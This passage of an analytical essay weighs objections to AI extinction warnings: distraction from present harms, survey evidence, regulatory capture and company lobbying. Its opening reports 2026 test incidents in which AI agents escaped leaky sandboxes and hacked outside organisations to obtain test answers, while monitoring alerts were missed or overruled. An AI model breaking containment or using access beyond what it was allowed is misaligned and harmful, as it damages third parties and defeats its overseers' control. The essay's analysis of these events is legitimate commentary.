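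LeCun said that the incidents gave him "zero concerns" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He argued that the agents had done what people asked and that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed", so better engineering would have prevented all the incidents.

This is a good description of Anthropic's cases. Anthropic itself thought they were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which an AI pursues something its developers did not intend. It saw no evidence that any model had pursued a goal of its own. The description fits OpenAI's case less well. OpenAI had asked the models for solutions to hacking problems, but nobody had asked them to steal the solutions from another company. They got out through a flaw that even the software's maker had not known about. Designers can fix such flaws once they know of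 them, but a more capable model is likely to find others.

LeCun's explanation also weakens his 2023 case for confidence, which rested partly on sandbox testing. The companies did test their models in sandboxes, and the models got out. The fact that the agents were following instructions is not very reassuring either, because a harmful subgoal was one of Bengio's four routes to disaster. In Chan's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, an expert named Gan warned that an agent free to choose its own methods may satisfy an objective in ways its developers never intended.

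The incidents also tested the checkpoints on a small scale. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by the agents on 27 June, weeks before the disclosure, and the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, and nobody noticed it until the review in July. The warning signs existed, as Schneier and Richards and colleagues had expected, but people missed or misjudged them.

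None of this comes close to showing that AI will cause extinction. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI deactivated the most capable of the models. OpenAI and Anthropic had both removed safeguards for the tests, and Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the attacks. The models were trying to get test answers, and neither company reported that they tried to gain lasting power or resist shutdown. The break-ins support the premise that a capable system may use harmful means to reach a narrow goal, but they provide little evidence about whether any system could overpower humanity.

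In Seoul on 12 October, LeCun said that today's AI is not clever enough to control humanity, and that no superhuman machine will appear overnight because progress comes gradually in many fields. The Korean article *Yann LeCun: "AI ruling humanity is science fiction"* (Park, 2026) also reports his view that AI merely reproduces existing knowledge outside mathematics and software development. That exception is large, because the agents needed only skill with software to get out. In May he had called AI tools "still not very good at reasoning", according to Capacity's *Don't listen to CEOs*. Even if he is right about the systems of 2026, it does not follow that the danger is too distant to plan for.

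### What talk of extinction is supposed to displace

Ng's letter quotes Emily Bender, who said that AI doomsaying distracts people from real harms: "discrimination, surveillance, pollution of the information ecosystem, data theft, labor exploitation". The Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, answered the Statement by reissuing a response that Gebru, Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major had written to the pause letter. They wrote that the harms follow "from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* reported that they wanted regulators to work on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, dismissed extinction from AI as a "ghost story" that diverted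 attention from the problems regulation needed to solve.

*Nature* took the same side in a June 2023 editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes the editorial.

Most of these critics asserted that attention would shift, but Richards and colleagues explained how. They argued that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about what matters, so a prominent warning can draw a whole field towards one subject. They concluded that if preventing extinction becomes a global priority, work on surveillance, biased decisions and the effects of AI on workers will lose attention and money.

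The distraction objection rests on the doubtful assumption that the attention the Statement won would otherwise have gone to present harms. Time and money are limited, but a minister who spends an afternoon on extinction might otherwise have spent it on labour law, or on something unrelated to AI.

Richards and colleagues also argued that a remedy for future dangers can worsen present harms, even when both get enough attention. Limits on releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make sense against a system that might escape human control, but they could also make AI less transparent and help monopolies.

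The bioethicist Nancy Jecker also raised the question of who decides what is urgent. She said in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* that most people in the technology industry need not fear that a biased algorithm will deny them a job, a bank loan or parole. This may explain why they overlook present harms, but it does not show that they are wrong about future ones.

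### The people who control AI

Lazar and colleagues also wanted more work on present harms, but for a different reason. They argued that the greatest dangers of a technology have usually come from the people who control it and use it to gain power and wealth. In their view, the company heads who signed the Statement were best placed to gain such power, and the rules these executives proposed would entrench it.

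This argument can hold even if extinction is possible. Lazar and colleagues accepted that the risk might have grown and wanted it to be part of the discussion without dominating it. They recommended building institutions that could deal with existing AI and would then be ready for new dangers. They asked why anyone should trust governments to address future harms if those governments will not do the hard work of addressing present ones. They also asked whether a democratic majority anywhere wanted anyone to create "god-like" AI.

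The events of 2026 support part of this argument. People at the companies chose to reduce the safeguards, and people at OpenAI let the test continue after the alert. But the models found the way out themselves, and no one would have learned how to contain them just by holding their owners accountable. Governments would need both rules for companies and technical research on controlling AI, and they could easily neglect the research if they saw people as the only source of the danger.

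### What the surveys found

Hendrycks denied that anyone had to choose between addressing present harms and addressing extinction risk. Popular Science quoted him as calling it "reckless to exclusively prioritize present harms" and equally reckless to ignore them. Häggström suggests that both causes might gain, because a warning about extinction might make people take AI's effects on society more seriously in general, and some of the new interest might go to present harms. If total attention to AI is fixed, any attention to extinction must instead come from other AI problems, and which of the two happens is an empirical question.

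Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim of distraction in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as an existential threat, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The items were real headlines and opening lines that ChatGPT had rewritten in a single newspaper style so that tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how great their impact would be.

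The items about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effect on ratings of immediate harms was less consistent:

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
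| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Only the February increase was statistically significant after adjustment for the number of tests. The fall in perceived impact, the one result that favours the distraction argument, was close to significant but did not appear in the larger June experiment. Participants in that experiment also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

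Two smaller pieces of evidence also suggest that present harms can compete successfully for the public's concern. Häggström describes an experiment by Friedrich (2023) in which people who had first read about the dangers of advanced AI gave more support to dealing with present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which tested messages on 1,063 people, argues that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health.

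### Lawmakers' time and research money

The distraction argument, however, assumes that attention to one danger leaves less for others, which need not be true of the concern people report. A participant can rate every danger ten out of ten, but a parliament that debates one bill has less time for the next. Hoes and Gilardi also measured reactions to a few headlines, while officials and funders have followed the debate for years. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but as leaving open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

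There is less evidence about institutions. In late 2023 Grunewald, whose analysis Häggström discusses, compared several measures from before and after that spring's warnings about extinction. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Online searches for present harms and their prominent critics mostly held steady or rose, though searches about copyright may have fallen, and several of the critics gained followers faster than before. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. Ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

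These figures make it unlikely that support for such work suddenly collapsed. They cannot show what the same groups would have received without the warnings, because ChatGPT had raised interest in everything connected with AI. A group's grants can also grow while its share of all AI funding shrinks, and funders often take many months to change what they fund.

The Bletchley summit is the clearest sign that concern about extinction drew attention away from present harms. Three of its four round tables on risks dealt with subjects related to extinction, and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. The British organisers said that they did not mean to play down present harms, which they thought national governments and existing international talks could handle better. Surveys of the public cannot show whether ministers later gave those harms the time they had not received at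 Bletchley.

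## The objection that AI companies signed out of self-interest

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a warning about technology that their own companies were building, and many critics suspected that they stood to gain from the warning. Some thought it advertised the power of the companies' products. Others thought it would encourage rules that large companies could afford to follow and small ones could not. A third group blamed an ideology that leads people in the industry to exaggerate remote dangers. These suspicions need different evidence, because the executives could have used the warning as advertising without believing it, whereas the ideological explanation assumes they were sincere.

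### Danger as advertising

In March 2023, before the Statement, the Los Angeles Times columnist Brian Merchant wrote that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI was good marketing for an executive like Altman. His newspaper repeated the remark in its report on the Statement, *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023). In Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’*, Bender called the Statement a "media stunt" and said it made the technology look far more powerful and effective than it was.

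HeraldNet's *We should worry more about AI’s creators than AI itself* explains how a warning could help sales. A customer who hears that AI might one day wipe out humanity may conclude that it can certainly transform a business today. The column notes that Hassabis and his co-founder Shane Legg spoke openly about the existential threat when they first raised money for DeepMind, more than a decade earlier. An opinion piece in Undark extended the suspicion to scientists, who can make their work look important by saying it could end human existence.

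If marketing were the main motive, the companies should warn most when they have something to sell and stop when a warning would lose them customers. The DeepMind story is evidence that such warnings don't necessarily scare investors away. It also shows that Hassabis was expressing this fear long before ChatGPT created a mass market for AI.

Ng repeated the accusation in September 2026, telling Bloomberg TV that warnings of extinction were "much more science fiction than science" and that the industry was stoking fear for publicity and to shape regulation, as it had earlier in the boom. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, pointed out that the new wave began with Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, and that her outlet's reporting had found people imitating one another but no sign of coordination. Publicity for the company is also an unlikely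 motive for Coxon, who attacked it and gave up shares in it. Even LeCun, who is as dismissive of the danger as Ng, called the warnings bad marketing, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*.

### Rules that keep out rivals

The accusation of regulatory capture also appeared on the day of the Statement. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz noted that CAIS's funding was opaque and speculated that the publicity about AI's dangers might be linked to executives' calls for regulation. The Los Angeles Times compared these calls with those of Facebook and other social media companies, which had asked for regulation and then had a say when lawmakers wrote it. CAIS did not immediately answer the newspaper's questions about its funding. *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR* (Wong, 2023), published in the Atlantic, observed that the Statement followed a tour of several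 weeks in which executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had called for limited regulation.

Regulation can protect large companies in two ways. First, they can more easily afford to comply. A safety test that costs a million dollars is a small expense for a company with billions in revenue, but it could ruin a start-up. Second, a law that requires monitoring or a shutdown switch could amount to a ban on releasing open-weight models. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers can monitor its customers and switch the model off, but a developer who has let the public download a model can do neither.

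Ng told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large technology companies were creating fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. In a statement to a US Senate forum that December, he said that large companies hyped fear to obtain rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. He put the chance that AI causes human extinction at about one in 10 million over a century, which amounts to an expected loss of 800 lives. Anyone who shares his estimate will look for another reason why companies warn of extinction.

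LeCun made the same accusation on X that October, writing that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were lobbying to capture AI regulation, and that scientists who shared their fears were supplying arguments to people who wanted to ban open research. He warned that if the lobbying succeeded, a few companies would control AI. LeCun had an interest of his own, since he worked for Meta, which was releasing open-weight models, and by 2026 he was running an AI company in Paris. People on both sides of the dispute have money at stake, so a financial interest alone doesn't show who is wrong.

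Ng and LeCun's claim can be tested against the companies' lobbying. If the claim is right, the companies should be lobbying for rules that fall on small firms and open-weight developers, and against rules that fall mainly on themselves.

### The charge of ideology

Vice connected the pause letter with longtermism, the view that improving the far future is one of the most important moral tasks, and criticised the Statement for a similar neglect of the present. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres turned this into a broader theory in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for seven movements:

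- Transhumanism, the aim of enhancing human beings through technology.
- Extropianism, an optimistic early branch of transhumanism.
- Singularitarianism, the expectation that machines smarter than people will abruptly transform the world.
- Cosmism, which in its modern form looks forward to humans merging with machines and spreading through space.
- Rationalism, an internet community devoted to better reasoning.
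- Effective altruism, which tries to do the most good with limited resources.
- Longtermism.

Gebru and Torres trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that the same ideas inspire people to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds humans at most tasks) and to describe it as either a path to utopia or a threat to everyone.

On this theory the company heads may mean what they say. If it is right, we would expect people with ties to these movements to express the fear even when doing so hurts their own interests, and AI researchers without such ties to worry much less. LeCun seems to have moved towards this explanation. In October 2026 he called effective altruism "super toxic", said its followers in AI companies suffered from "paranoia", and called Amodei "deluded". As Constantin notes, Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic have sympathised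 with effective altruism and attended its events, though Amodei denies being an adherent.

LeCun cannot easily hold both that Amodei believes in the danger and that he invented it to keep out competitors, although a deluded executive can still lobby for rules that suit the company. The origin of a belief also does not make it false. If effective altruists worried about AI before most people did, they may have been prejudiced or just early to notice a real danger, and only the arguments about the danger itself can settle which.

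### Hinton's departure and Alexander's reply

Hinton answered Ng on X at the end of October 2023. He wrote that he had left Google to speak freely about the existential threat, and that this did not fit the theory of a conspiracy by big technology companies. His reply is a good answer to the claim that all the warnings come from people protecting their business, but it has little bearing on Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who continued to run their companies.

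The blogger Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, gave a longer defence after the warnings of September 2026. He argued that experts outside the big companies were just as concerned as those inside, that the company heads had given the same warnings before they had companies, and that the kind of plot critics described would be "incredibly dumb".

For the first argument, Alexander cited Hinton, Bengio and several people who gave up jobs or money. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him about $2 million in shares. Alexander overstated Hinton's independence when he wrote that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, because Hinton had worked at Google until spring 2023. But leaving made it easier for Hinton to criticise the industry and did not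 obviously benefit Google.

The evidence for the second argument is strongest for Amodei. In October 2013, when he did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, he had a long discussion with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about the risk that superintelligence might destroy humanity. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he mainly worked on safety and hoped that organisations building AI could be made to cooperate. It is therefore very unlikely that he invented the fear in 2023 to sell a chatbot. But a long-held belief can become useful to a company, and this history does not show that he disregarded his company's interests when he signed the statement.

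### What researchers outside the companies think

Alexander also relied on a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, led by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. The researchers had presented papers at major conferences, and most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it to a similarly severe degree, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

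The question covers more than the Statement does, because permanent disempowerment could mean that people survive but no longer control their future. A researcher who answered 10% may therefore have put extinction itself much lower. Answers also vary with the wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the previous year's survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences and journals. The journal version (Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart) reports that between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question. One version of the question had 1,321 answers, with a median of 5% and an average of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

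Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that critics of the 2023 survey objected to how it framed the question. Asking researchers for the probability of a catastrophe may make it seem more plausible, and people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer such a survey. There is also no tested method for turning these intuitions into reliable probabilities, so the figures are weak evidence about how large the danger is.

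The survey answers that Alexander cites came from a mostly academic group, which is evidence that concern about AI risk extends beyond company boardrooms and a small ideological movement. But the figures do not compare researchers inside companies with those outside, so they don't show whether the two groups are equally worried. The Undark piece also raised a reason for caution about academics, who may gain grants and prestige if the public thinks their subject could decide the fate of humanity. That motive is real but diffuse, and it would apply to researchers studying almost any serious danger.

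### How belief and profit can go together

The company heads who signed the statement may be sincere and right even if they profit from the warning, just as an epidemiologist who owns shares in a vaccine company can be when warning of an epidemic. In his October 2026 essay *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball accused Silicon Valley of promoting a myth of very clever men whose inventions nobody else can understand. He added that the myth had been so successful that "they now seem to believe this myth themselves". This doesn't require a conspiracy, because people who believe they are building the most important technology in history are more likely to start AI companies, and investors who share the belief are more likely to fund them.

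In the constitution it wrote for Claude, Anthropic calls its strategy "a calculated bet" (quoted in Lansing, 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*). It argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be among the leaders. The argument is coherent, but any ambitious company would also want to build the strongest models and sell enough of them to stay in front. Anthropic's doing so is therefore almost no evidence of its motives. Cases in which safety and profit conflict are more informative, and many of them concern legislation.

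### What the companies asked lawmakers for

In 2022, the year before the Statement, OpenAI lobbied EU officials to weaken parts of the AI Act, according to European Commission documents that TIME reported on in June 2023. The company argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as high-risk, a category with strict legal duties. The draft over which Altman threatened to leave Europe would also have required companies to publish summaries of the copyrighted material in their training data, according to Vice. These summaries might have exposed OpenAI to lawsuits and helped its competitors.

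OpenAI also opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety precautions from developers of models costing more than $100 million to train. OpenAI wanted the federal government to make such rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Anthropic's position was more mixed, although Lansing writes that it publicly opposed the bill too. In July 2024 Anthropic said it would support the bill if legislators amended it, and after they did, Amodei wrote to Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic later endorsed SB 53, a California law that Lansing calls far weaker.

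This conduct only partly fits the theory of regulatory capture. SB 1047 exempted small firms, so it would not have kept them out of the market by raising their costs. Meta and other supporters of open-weight models feared that the bill would discourage developers from releasing such models. A company trying to suppress open-weight models should have welcomed the bill, yet OpenAI joined Meta in opposing it. OpenAI behaved much more like a company that wanted lighter rules for itself. Such lobbying is ordinary, but it is also self-interested and hard to reconcile with signing a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

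Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. If the companies had expected talk of danger to bring rules that hurt only their rivals, they had miscalculated. The episode gives some support to Alexander's claim that such a plan would be foolish, but the companies could still have had one, and they could not have foreseen this outcome when they signed in 2023.

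Four months later, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine companies and their models, and have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Companies could pay the evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also override some state laws.

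Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates were "viscerally angry" because they thought the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the damage thresholds came from California law and that the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse. He conceded that parts of the draft could be improved and promised to clarify what states could still regulate. He also said the bill would not have prevented what happened to Anthropic in June, because it would leave export controls in place.

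Mowshowitz, who had signed the Statement, criticized Anthropic's draft bill in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He argued that because some mistakes with advanced AI cannot be undone, the government must be able to take a model down first and argue in court afterwards. He also objected that the government's only source of information inside the company would probably be an evaluator the company had chosen. He accepted that officials might abuse a power to block models, but thought Anthropic seemed to be putting its business interests first.

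The draft was stricter than no regulation, and its rules on evaluators would have given outsiders a formal role in checking Anthropic's work. But it favoured the companies on who can stop a model and how quickly, where caution and business conflicted most directly. In a letter on 30 November, Amodei again asked for federal rules that would bind all the leading AI companies. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that his proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", so he has had little success in shaping regulation so far.

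### The MisAnthropic Statement

By then CAIS had turned against one of its most prominent signatories. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, CAIS and a group of scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They wrote that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and that it uses "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public. They concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) says CAIS joined the coalition, while Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) names CAIS as the organiser. The contact addresses on the statement's website belong to CAIS.

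CAIS accused Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. It said that in February the company had dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules. It also accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, had already made a related criticism in *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. She said that Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used as marketing, and had always paid too little attention to ordinary present harms.

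Laurence Tribe, Bill McKibben and Hendrycks signed both this text and the 2023 Statement. Krueger, who had proposed the Statement, signed this text too. They still took the risk of extinction seriously and were objecting to how Anthropic responded to it. Other signers came from the opposite side, including Torres, who signed as an "Anti-TESCREAL Activist", and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Both sides could sign because the text attributes the warning about self-improving AI to Anthropic, so signers need not agree with it. As with the Statement, the many signatures show agreement on a short text but don't show why each person signed.

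The accusation about the safety policy is the most damaging for Anthropic, because keeping a promise to pause even if competitors continue would cost a company money. The "calculated bet" offers a defence, since a company that pauses alone may give the lead to a less careful one. But the same defence would excuse nearly any broken promise as long as a competitor remained in the race. Amodei gave a more concrete answer in his letter of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, though he did not present it as a reply to CAIS. He announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay cost more than an advertisement would have, but six weeks is short for a company whose chief executive had signed a warning about human extinction.
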